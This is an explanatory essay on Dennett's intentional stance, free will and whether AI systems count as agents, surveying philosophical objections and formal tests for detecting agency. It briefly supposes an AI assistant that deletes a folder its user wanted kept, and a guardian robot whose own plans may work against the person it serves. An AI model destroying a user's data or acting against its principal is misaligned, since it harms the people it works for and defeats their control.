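# Whether the Intentional Stance Licenses Saying That an AI System Is an Agent and Could Have Done Otherwise

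## What do the intentional stance and "could have done otherwise" mean?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor ascribes to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, then works out what a rational agent with them would do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer. People now take this stance towards many machines, usually without noticing. Philosophers disagree about what people can learn about a machine from the stance's success, beyond what the machine will do next, and part of that disagreement concerns the old problem of free will.

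A woman plays chess against a program whose code she has never seen. She captures its queen with her own on a square protected by one of its pawns. She expects the pawn to recapture, and it does. Going over the game afterwards, she says the program could have played something else, such as a rook check, which the rules allowed. Anyone can confirm her prediction by looking at the board, but it is much less clear how to test her claim about a move that never happened, or whether her successful prediction entitles her to make it.

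### Three ways to predict the move

The woman could have made her prediction in another way. Dennett describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. They differ in what the predictor has to know and how much she has to assume.

From the physical stance, she would use the laptop's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of her last click through the circuits until the picture on the screen changed. Dennett thought that this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor", because a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to follow. The advantage of the physical stance is that it doesn't assume that the machine works, so it is the only one of the three stances from which a person can predict a breakdown. For example, someone who sees that the laptop is standing in water can predict that the pawn won't move, even if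 they don't know how to play chess.

From the design stance, she would need the program. She would follow its instructions by hand to find the move they produce. She could ignore what the chips are made of, but she would have to assume that every part does the job its designer gave it. She could choose whether the smallest parts she considers are transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. But she would still have to carry out the computation, and if the program examines a very large number of positions, she would not finish in her lifetime. Dennett believed that by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex to predict this way, even for the people who designed them.

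To predict a chess program's move from the intentional stance, a person lists the program's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and the information it has. She then asks which move would be most rational given these. If the program can take an undefended queen with a pawn, she can predict the capture in a second. She doesn't need to examine the computer's physics or the program's code, but she has to assume that the program works as designed and that the design is good enough for it to find the rational move.

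That second assumption makes such predictions fragile, and Dennett acknowledges that they can fail in several ways. The goals and the information may not single out one best move, as when two pawns could take the queen equally well. The predictor may be wrong about what information the machine has, which can include information about her own habits. Dennett's example is a computer that has information about his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. She may also be the worse player. If the program had left her queen standing because it had found a forced mate that she missed, her prediction would have failed. And nobody can foresee a design flaw from this stance, such as a bug that makes the program undervalue queens.

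Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict in this way an intentional system. He treats the choice between stances as practical. One person can treat a machine as an opponent, another can treat it as a design to improve, and a third can treat it as a broken appliance. A single person can also switch between these attitudes without contradicting herself.

### Determinism and the dispute about free will

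Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of a system or world at one time, together with its laws, fixes everything it does later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it similarly, in terms of natural law. A music box, for example, plays the same tune whenever it has the same cylinder and the same winding.

Computers behave like this too, including those that seem to vary their play. Dennett and Christopher Taylor make the point with chess, in a passage quoted in *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* on the website Information Philosopher. A computer restarted from cold and running the same program will produce exactly the same series of games. This holds even if the program uses "random" numbers, since an ordinary random-number generator also yields the same digits after every restart. The site replies that a computer with access to real quantum randomness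 would not repeat itself. Dennett had allowed for that in 1971, when he mentioned a radium "randomizer" as the kind of component that would make the difference. We will assume for now that the laptop has no such component and that its program is deterministic.

In a deterministic world, what happens depends on what people do, and what they do depends on what they know. Determinism therefore differs from fatalism, the idea that something will happen no matter what anyone does, though the two are easy to confuse. As Dennett told *Reason* magazine, "Fatalism is determinism with you left out." If the woman had kept her queen at home, for example, the pawn would have had nothing to capture.

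Suppose that a man in a restaurant orders soup because the day is cold and he likes soup, and nobody pressures him. Suppose also that determinism is true, so the state of the world a week earlier, together with the laws of nature, already fixed that he would order it. A compatibilist holds that he may still have ordered freely, because free will can exist even if determinism is true. An incompatibilist holds that if determinism is true, he did not order freely, and nobody has ever done anything freely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) explains, incompatibilism is a thesis about what determinism would rule out, so a person can hold it without believing that the world is deterministic.

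Incompatibilists who think that people have free will, and that determinism must therefore be false, are called libertarians (the political view is unrelated). Those who accept determinism and reject free will are called hard determinists. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which just over 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, 13 per cent libertarianism and 12 per cent hard determinism.

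### The narrow and the broad reading

Much of this dispute depends on what the woman meant when she said of the program, "It could have done otherwise." The sentence has two readings, and a person can accept it on one and reject it on the other.

On the narrow reading, "could have done otherwise" means that something else could have happened given exactly the same prior state and the same laws of nature. The standard example comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who described missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were", including the grass, the wind and his own state.

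On the broad reading, "could have done otherwise" means that the other thing happens in some prior states similar but not identical to the actual one. Dennett's example is a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It can do 80, but not with the accelerator exactly where it is now. A driver who says it can do 80 is describing what the car does when conditions change a little, and nobody thinks he is mistaken.

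Dennett thinks Austin misdescribed what he meant. Austin had added that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed the putt. If he lined up ten more and sank nine, almost everybody would take that as good evidence that he could have holed the first. But by then the sun would be lower, the green drier, and Austin a little more tired or more relaxed. The trials are evidence about his ability as a golfer because the conditions vary.

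A little notation makes the difference exact. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, start from possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete description of one way the universe might go. Let X be a set of such worlds and A an event. Then

◇<sub>X</sub> A

means that A happens in at least one world in X. "Austin could have holed the putt" becomes the claim that some world in X contains Austin holing it. Both readings fit this formula, and the only thing that changes is X.

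On the narrow reading, X contains only worlds that share the actual laws and the actual state of things up to the moment in question. If determinism is true, the laws and that state fix what comes next, so every world in X continues exactly as the actual world did, and ◇<sub>X</sub> A is true only if A actually happened. Nothing in a deterministic world could therefore have done otherwise in the narrow sense. This holds for a champion golfer and a hopeless one alike, because the derivation doesn't depend on skill.

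On the broad reading, X also contains worlds that differ somewhat from the actual one beforehand, so the answer depends on how much difference the speaker allows. Taylor and Dennett point out that X can be too wide. Even if Austin is an utterly incompetent golfer, there are worlds in which he takes years of expensive lessons, becomes a champion and holes the putt, but these should not make it true that he could have holed it. Taylor and Dennett therefore limit X to worlds close to the actual one, and accept that "close" is vague.

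So if the program is deterministic, the woman's remark about the rook check is false on the narrow reading. On the broad reading it may be true, depending on which changes she has in mind, such as another second of computing time or a slightly different weight on attacking the king.

### Four claims

The woman passed from a good prediction to a claim about another choice without noticing any distance between them. Written out, the route has four claims:

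1. Treating the program as an agent predicts it well.
2. The program is an agent.
3. The program had options.
4. The program could have chosen another option.

The first is about the predictor's success, and a record of her correct and incorrect predictions would settle it. In 1971 Dennett claimed no more than this. He defined an intentional system as something that people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and said explicitly that the definition does not claim such systems really have them. A predictor can call the states she ascribes beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and her calculation gives the same result.

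Claim 2 is about the machine. An interpretivist, who thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in being well interpreted as having them, might accept it at once. Someone who thinks that agency requires consciousness or a certain kind of inner organisation might not accept it until she has examined the machine's internals. She can find some support in Dennett's paper, where he holds that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's design.

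The third claim brings in alternatives, and the word "option" is ambiguous. It may mean a move that the rules permit, a move that the program represents while it computes, or a move within its abilities. The rook check was an option in the first sense, but nobody can tell from the rules alone whether it was one in the other two. Claim 3 does not always follow from claim 2, even though selecting among courses of action is a large part of what people expect of agents. When a king is in check and only one legal reply exists, we can predict the reply perfectly from the intentional stance, yet the player, human or machine, has no other move even in the weakest sense.

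Claim 4 adds an ability. Dennett's essay on Harris shows how much this adds by comparing a person who thoughtlessly plays her ace in bridge, when the six would have been better, with a robotic doll that always plays its highest card in the suit. The rules permit both to play the six. The doll would play high whatever the circumstances, whereas the person could have played the six if it had occurred to her, and in somewhat different circumstances it would have. Dennett concludes that she was free to play it and the doll was not. A compatibilist can accept this broad reading of claim 4 without giving up determinism. The word "chosen" also matters, because a car going at 60 could have been going at 80 without being an agent.

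A person can also accept the first three claims but not the fourth. In a review of Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) defends a view of open paths that would lead her to do this. He argues that when people think of several paths as open to them, they picture paths that branch off from the one actual past, under the actual laws of nature. A benefit at the end of a path matters to a person's deliberation only if she can "get there from here". If open paths must meet this condition, a deterministic player, human or artificial, never has more than one. Fischer quotes Dennett's challenge to explain why anyone should care about such a narrow notion of possibility when serious investigators of what is possible never use it. Fischer agrees that scientists often have good reason to use broader notions, but he denies that this makes the narrow one unimportant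 to freedom. He also holds, however, that moral responsibility does not require it.

The four claims matter for AI because people now have to explain, correct and sometimes blame systems whose internal computations nobody has worked through. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a folder its user wanted to keep. The user's explanation, that the assistant mistook the files for duplicates, may need only claim 1. A developer trying to fix the fault wants to know which other instructions or training would have led the assistant to keep the folder, which is a question about possibility in the broad sense. The complaint that the assistant could have asked first is an instance of claim 4. If the user means it as blame, the reading of "could have" matters a good deal, since philosophers typically take free will to be a necessary condition of moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's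 *Compatibilism* (2004) notes.

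## Does predicting a system well as an agent make it an agent?

In 1971 Dennett left open whether a chess computer really has beliefs, but in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) he argues that any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". On this view, to have a particular belief is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. If this form of interpretivism is right, the woman at the chessboard can infer claim 2 directly from claim 1, because a program that has beliefs and desires and acts on them is an agent in the ordinary philosophical sense.

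One worry is that this criterion would count everything as an agent. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives us predictions we have no other practical way to make.

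But what is practical depends on the observer. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting the room warmer. If having beliefs depended on what observers can't work out, the same machine would have beliefs relative to one person but not to a cleverer one.

### The Martian physicists

The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection with a story, which Dennett retells, about Martians who are superb physicists. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the Dow Jones index's close days in advance, without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. If people are to them what thermostats are to engineers, it seems that people are believers only relative to observers with limited minds.

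Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and nobody can see this without thinking about what people believe and want.

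He then imagines a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian. They hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking the caller whether he is really coming home within the hour with his boss and telling him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian.

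Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling is already treating him as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians could fail to apply the intentional stance to us but could not lack the concepts it uses, since beings who theorise and communicate have to apply those concepts to themselves.

A Martian with unlimited computing power could also work out what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, and do the same for every other variation. So the Martians could make every particular prediction, but they would not see that all these cases are of one kind. This is enough to answer Nozick, because whether the stance would succeed with a given system doesn't depend on who is looking or whether anyone tries it. But someone could agree that the pattern in the broker's behaviour is objective and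 still think that belief is something separate that usually produces the pattern.

### Patterns with errors in them

People forget things and contradict themselves, so any such pattern in their behaviour is imperfect. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses printed dots to explain how an imperfect pattern can be real. Each picture starts with a pattern he calls "bar code", which has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row repeats ten black dots followed by ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares. Random noise then changes some of the dots.

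Someone can send such a picture exactly by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is shorter than the full list. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a real pattern, even if nobody ever finds it.

We can put rough numbers on this with standard information theory. If noise flips a proportion *p* of the dots at random, the most economical list of exceptions takes about

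900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits,

plus a little for stating the rule. With 1 per cent noise this comes to about 73 bits, with 10 per cent about 422, and with 25 per cent about 730. With 50 per cent it comes to 900, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett includes a picture like this, and although the same program printed it, he denies that it contains the pattern in any useful sense.

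Someone who only wants to bet on the next dot can ignore the exceptions. With 10 per cent noise, a gambler who always bets on bar code will lose one bet in ten and still get rich. Dennett imagines two such gamblers, Jones and Brown. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work for each bet. Both make money, and Dennett counts both of their patterns as real.

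He extends the argument from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or she could work out White's best move. The second method takes vastly less computation, though it would sometimes fail because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck the computer. Every cell is visible, yet someone who knew only the rule and the cells would not know that a game of chess was going on.

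Two interpretations of the same person may both predict her well over many years and still differ about some crucial decision. Dennett accepts that, on this account of belief, there may then be no further fact about which of them describes her real beliefs. A system could therefore be an agent even if there is no exact answer to what it wants.

### Where to stop between thermostats and people

Dennett applies the stance widely, to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician told him wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking another. He describes how a very poor example of a believer could gradually turn into a good one, and doesn't try to separate real believers from things that only behave as if they had beliefs.

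A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen states that we might call beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and if connected to other equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well. Suppose engineers give it a camera that recognises shivering people, a microphone so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, its internal states would suit fewer other jobs. Eventually nobody can think of another setting in which the device would work, and Dennett says we can then call its states beliefs about heat and about this very room.

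Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts much of this but wants a condition that excludes thermostats. His unity condition allows us to speak of beliefs and desires only when doing so unites cases that no single mechanism linking one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement would unite. Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so it adds nothing to say that the animal wants food. Another animal may look for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but in each the animal does something likely to bring it food in surroundings of that kind, even if it sometimes fails.

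The condition also helps us decide which beliefs to ascribe. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to think that a leopard is near, or may only want them to climb a tree. If it also cries when the useful response to a leopard would be something other than climbing, only the claim about the leopard covers all the cases.

Dennett could accept most of this. In a passage that Bennett quotes, he agrees that the availability of a very simple mechanical explanation counts against an intentional one. They still disagree about simple systems, which Dennett calls intentional systems of no interest and Bennett would say are not genuine intentional systems. Bennett doesn't draw a sharp line either, since cases can be more or less unified, but he points out that some things can still have too little unity to qualify. The woman's chess program seems to have much more than that. The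 positions in which it wins a queen may look nothing alike, and the winning moves may have nothing in common except that they help it to win.

### Mistakes that make sense

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to the assumption of rationality behind the intentional stance. People often fail to believe what they ought to believe, and everyday psychology allows for this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich concludes that the boy isn't good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. An astronaut who can see an asteroid through his window may forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. In both cases, we explain the mistake by ascribing beliefs to someone who failed to draw the right conclusions from them. A perfectly rational system never fails in this way, so if we define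 belief as what such a system has, we can't use beliefs to explain these mistakes.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. In one, which Stich calls the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal of rationality and holds that when people are seriously irrational, no coherent description of their beliefs exists, so the predictor has to fall back on the design stance. Dennett supports this by arguing that evolution will have given creatures mostly true beliefs. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will have many false beliefs about food, but it may live longer.

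On the soft line, a predictor starts from the ideal and corrects it with what she learns about people's actual mistakes. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that everyone relies on such knowledge, but insists that it supplements a framework of rationality. Stich prefers this line, but he thinks the ideal contributes nothing to it. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves. We easily understand mistakes that we might make, and we stop ascribing beliefs when someone's reasoning becomes too strange to imagine.

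A predictor who holds the hard line treats the boy's mistakes as the gambler Jones treats stray dots, as noise to allow for. But the mistakes aren't random. The boy probably makes more of them with larger sums, so a predictor who knows that he is weak at arithmetic will do better, as Brown does. I think Stich is right that ideal rationality can't be the whole of our notion of belief. Interpretivists can accept this, because the better predictor still ascribes beliefs and desires, and they can still judge her ascriptions by their success. Stich's own account has an awkward consequence, which is that if we measure others against ourselves, we will struggle to ascribe beliefs to a program that reasons well but makes mistakes no human would make.

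### Borrowed meaning

John Searle, another American philosopher, has a different objection, based on intentionality, the philosophers' term for how thoughts are about things. An encyclopedia contains information about things only because people wrote it and use it for that purpose. Searle says it has derived intentionality, whereas human thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's use of them. If a chess program's data are about the board only in the way print is about its subject, the program itself believes nothing.

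Dennett answers with the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. If the new owner chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, the internal state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle can agree with all of this, because the machine is an artefact and its states mean whatever its users need them to mean.

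In Dennett's second story, someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century goes to sleep in a capsule and leaves a robot to protect the capsule until 2401. The robot has to find energy, escape danger and bargain with other robots for centuries without instructions. It will form its own plans, and some of them may work against the sleeper. On Searle's view, it still has only derived intentionality, because someone built it to serve a purpose. But Dennett thinks people are in the same position. He takes up Richard Dawkins's idea that natural selection produced living bodies as survival machines for genes. So if a derived purpose rules out real beliefs, people don't have real beliefs either.

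A defender of Searle can reject the comparison because evolution, as Dennett himself stresses, has no foresight and represents nothing, so it had no purposes to pass on. Bennett, who sides with Dennett on most things, also doubts that evolution belongs in the argument, because people ascribed thoughts to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He bases such ascriptions on how the animal behaves, and would behave, in different surroundings. This answers Searle more simply, since it makes the builder's purposes irrelevant to whether a machine has beliefs.

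The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position in between. He thought that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was new but might acquire it by learning. If he was right, it matters whether engineers write a program's responses by hand or train it. Jerry Fodor objected that no clear moment separates learning what a state means from using it, and Dretske needed such a moment to say when the machine first makes a mistake. Dennett's stories and Bennett's point remove one reason for being sure that no existing program could have beliefs, but they don't establish that any does.

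### The wrong insides

Ned Block's objection is harder for an interpretivist to answer. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would be as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a thoughtful person, but it never works anything out. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and that any intelligence we see in the machine's replies belongs to the people who compiled the conversations.

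Nobody could build Block's table. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need entries for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different histories, which is more than the number of atoms in the Sun. Dennett relies on such practical limits when he says that his criterion, which looks shallow, severely restricts what can be inside a genuine believer. A device that copes flexibly with a changing world has to have a rich internal organisation, so coping well is very good evidence of the right organisation. But Block's objection is about what would follow if the table existed. Dennett holds that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, so to be consistent he should count the table as one.

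Dennett does accept a milder case. Stich describes Dennett's two robots, Ruth and Sally, which both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like. Sally's program uses quite different computations, and her delays and slips may differ from Mary's, but Dennett says that Mary's beliefs predict Sally's actions just as well as they predict Ruth's. He makes a similar point with pictures made of dots. In one set, he prints bars by following a strict rule and adding noise. In another, he scatters dots loosely around five centres and then sharpens the edges by letting small groups of neighbouring dots "vote". He thinks that it can be rational to ignore the difference and call both patterns bar code. That is good advice for betting on the dots, but Block would deny that it is good advice for working out what kind of thing one is dealing with.

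Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, whose movements a computer on Mars controls by radio. It seems like an ordinary person to everyone who meets it. In a reply that Stich quotes, Dennett concedes that we would be right to change our minds about some "people" if we discovered they were organic puppets under Martian control. Stich thinks this concession abandons Dennett's own criterion. The puppets are just as predictable as before, so by that criterion they should still be believers.

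An interpretivist could answer that we had picked out the wrong system. If someone jams the radio signal, the body collapses, so we had been successfully predicting the body together with whatever controls it. This answer works well if the controllers are living Martians, who have beliefs of their own, but not if the controller is a table like Block's, because then the larger system has the wrong insides too.

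### Success as evidence

Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of an intentional explanation as an indicator of agency. List thinks many people will find it too interpretivist to say that a system is an agent by definition if we can predict it well by treating it as one. A driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, but having a licence isn't what makes someone able to drive. Likewise, physicists explain many things by assuming that gravity exists, and their success is evidence that it does. List thinks the evidence for agency is especially good when we can't explain a system adequately without the intentional stance.

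List defines an agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent an outcome to be achieved or rank several such outcomes. A system could behave as if it had states with these roles even if it lacked them, and Block's table seems to be an example.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the woman starts with even odds on whether her chess program is an agent. She thinks a long run of successful predictions is nine times as likely if it is one, so after such a run she puts the probability at 90 per cent. Then she reads the code and finds only an enormous table of positions and replies. If she thinks a program that plays this well is a hundred times as likely to be such a table if it is not an agent as if it is, the odds become 9 to 100, and her probability falls to about 8 per cent. Her predictions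 were as accurate as ever, so if predictive success were the definition of agency, finding the table could not have changed her answer.

A system can also be an agent when the indicator is missing, just as someone without a licence may drive well. A program may play so much better than the woman that she can't predict its moves, but this wouldn't show that it has no goals. Nozick's Martians also become less troubling. They don't need the intentional stance, so they lack one source of evidence that people are agents, but this doesn't affect whether people are agents.

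Finding an algorithm counts against agency only if it is the wrong kind of algorithm. List points out that we can describe a person as a system of neurons without making it false that she votes for reasons, and he says the same about levels of description in a computer. But to recognise the wrong kind of algorithm, we need to know what makes an internal state a belief. An interpretivist can challenge List on this with the vending machine, whose state changed its meaning while its insides stayed the same. List's amendment therefore depends on an account of representation that doesn't itself rely on successful interpretation.

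It also leaves open how much evidence a record of behaviour can supply, which some researchers have tried to settle with mathematical tests. But if Dennett is right, reading the code can change the woman's mind about whether the program is an agent only if it changes what she expects the program to do, whereas if List is right, it can change her mind even if she still predicts the same moves.

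## Can agency be detected from behaviour alone?

Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tried to formalise the intentional stance mathematically. They use a record of what a system does, or experiments on it, to produce a probability, a score or a diagram that identifies the agents. Their tests give different results even for systems as simple as thermostats, partly because they use different evidence and partly because each leaves some choices to the observer.

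### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting the same behaviour. A device is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent is a goal plus a planner that works out which actions best achieve it. In the agent model, which allows for mistakes, the system takes one of the best actions at each step with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

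The observer needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, with a starting weight for each entry. She then works out how probable the recorded outputs are under each list as a whole. If we call these probabilities M<sub>agent</sub> and M<sub>device</sub>, and she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>).

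In an invented example, a robot turns left or right at each of five junctions. If it is an agent, its goal is either a charger or a door, which always lie in opposite directions. The observer gives each goal half the weight and assumes that an agent takes the best turn nine times in ten. All five turns lead towards the charger. They have a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the charger is the goal and almost zero if the door is, so M<sub>agent</sub> is about 0.295. If the robot is a device, it follows a fixed rule that assigns a turn to each of the four wall colours found at the junctions. If all 2⁴, or 16, such rules have equal weight and exactly one fits all five turns, M<sub>device</sub> is 1/16, or 0.0625. If agent and device were equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot is an agent is now 0.295 / (0.295 + 0.0625), or about 83 per cent.

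If the walls came in only two colours, there would be four rules. One of them fits, so M<sub>device</sub> would rise to 0.25 and the probability of an agent would fall to about 54 per cent. The robot makes the same turns in both cases, but a simple device is more likely to make them when there are only two colours.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method compares devices, which react to the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle, with agents, which each have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. There are more than 10¹⁴ possible device rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability was about 99.9 per cent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps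 to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because a device was even less likely to take that route. The experimenters could make the triangle follow any path, so these results describe its paths and not anything inside it.

The results also depend on which agents and devices the observer lists. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned back towards the green one. It looked like an agent if the list included agents that change their minds, but otherwise a device explained the path better. The formula allows only agents and devices, so it gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither model predicted its movement well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the results depend on the lists and call their probability subjective.

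In a more general version, the observer considers every possible program and favours shorter descriptions. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally short.

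One difficulty with this version is that a list of all programs also contains planners. An observer can describe any agent as a device by adding a planner of fixed length, so the odds in favour of an agent have a ceiling, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs to weaken this effect. But the agent model is not penalised for its planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of each goal twice.

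### A goal for every policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give the observer much more to work with. She knows the system's whole policy, which means how it would respond, or how probable each response would be, after any sequence of inputs. She then looks for an imaginary environment that she can treat the system as believing in, along with an event that counts as success. Let S(π, e) be the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in environment e. She may ascribe this belief and goal to the system if

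S(π, e) ≥ S(π′, e) for every other policy π′.

The environment that the system is really in plays no part in the calculation.

Every system passes this test. In an environment where success is impossible, for example, all policies do equally well, so any policy is among the best. McGregor and colleagues therefore also look for environments in which a policy is the only best one. They prove that such environments exist for all deterministic policies, and only for deterministic policies.

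The proof, in the companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to "doom", after which success is impossible. A music box, for instance, plays exactly as it would if it believed that one wrong note would doom it. A random policy can't be the only best one because it is a mixture of other policies. If a robot tosses a coin to choose between left and right, its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always went left and if it always went right, and one of these must be at least as good as the average.

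McGregor and colleagues think this is a challenge for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues, since being the best policy for some goal doesn't distinguish one behaviour from another. An observer can meet the challenge by giving more weight to short descriptions. The music box's supposed goal takes about as long to describe as its tune, so this observer has no reason to describe the box as pursuing a goal rather than as a device. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet distinguish natural interpretations from silly ones. Their theorem rules out any test that accepts every goal. Tests that prefer simple goals are still possible, but their results depend on how the observer measures simplicity.

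The framework also shows how ascribed beliefs can stay consistent over time. If a policy is the best one for some environment, it is still the best after the next input and output for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it assumes the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a robot has already posted a letter, but it can't tell whether it has. It could post another by going left if it has, but must go right to post its first if it hasn't. Because it only needs to succeed once, it should go right, just as it would if it were sure that it had failed. An observer therefore can't tell from this choice how confident the robot is that it has already succeeded.

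Limited memory changes the result about random policies. To get home, a driver has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the two look identical and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always goes straight or always turns, he never gets home. If he goes straight with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2, so the only optimal policy for a driver without memory is to toss a coin at each junction.

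### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers need to look at more than what a system actually does to tell whether it is an agent. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. It gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and stops the water very well. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

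Researchers can test for agency by intervention, which means changing one part of the situation from outside. In one example, a mouse on ice tries to go to the square on its left or right, but slips the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten instead, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns this will start trying to go left. It will do the same if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four.

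The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they make cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, it will stop adapting to the ice, and they can conclude that it wanted to be on the right only for the cheese.

In general, the experimenters choose a set of variables and change the mechanism behind one of them, while they hold the other mechanisms fixed. If "do" marks an intervention, they draw an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to a system's decision rule whenever

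P(decision rule | do(mechanism of W = w)) ≠ P(decision rule | do(mechanism of W = w′))

for some pair of settings w and w′. After further experiments like the one on the mouse's goal, they get a diagram that marks the decisions, the goals and the agents. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct if certain assumptions hold, one of which is that every agent chooses the best policy in every situation. The procedure can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if a human and a robot share the same goal, it treats them as a single agent.

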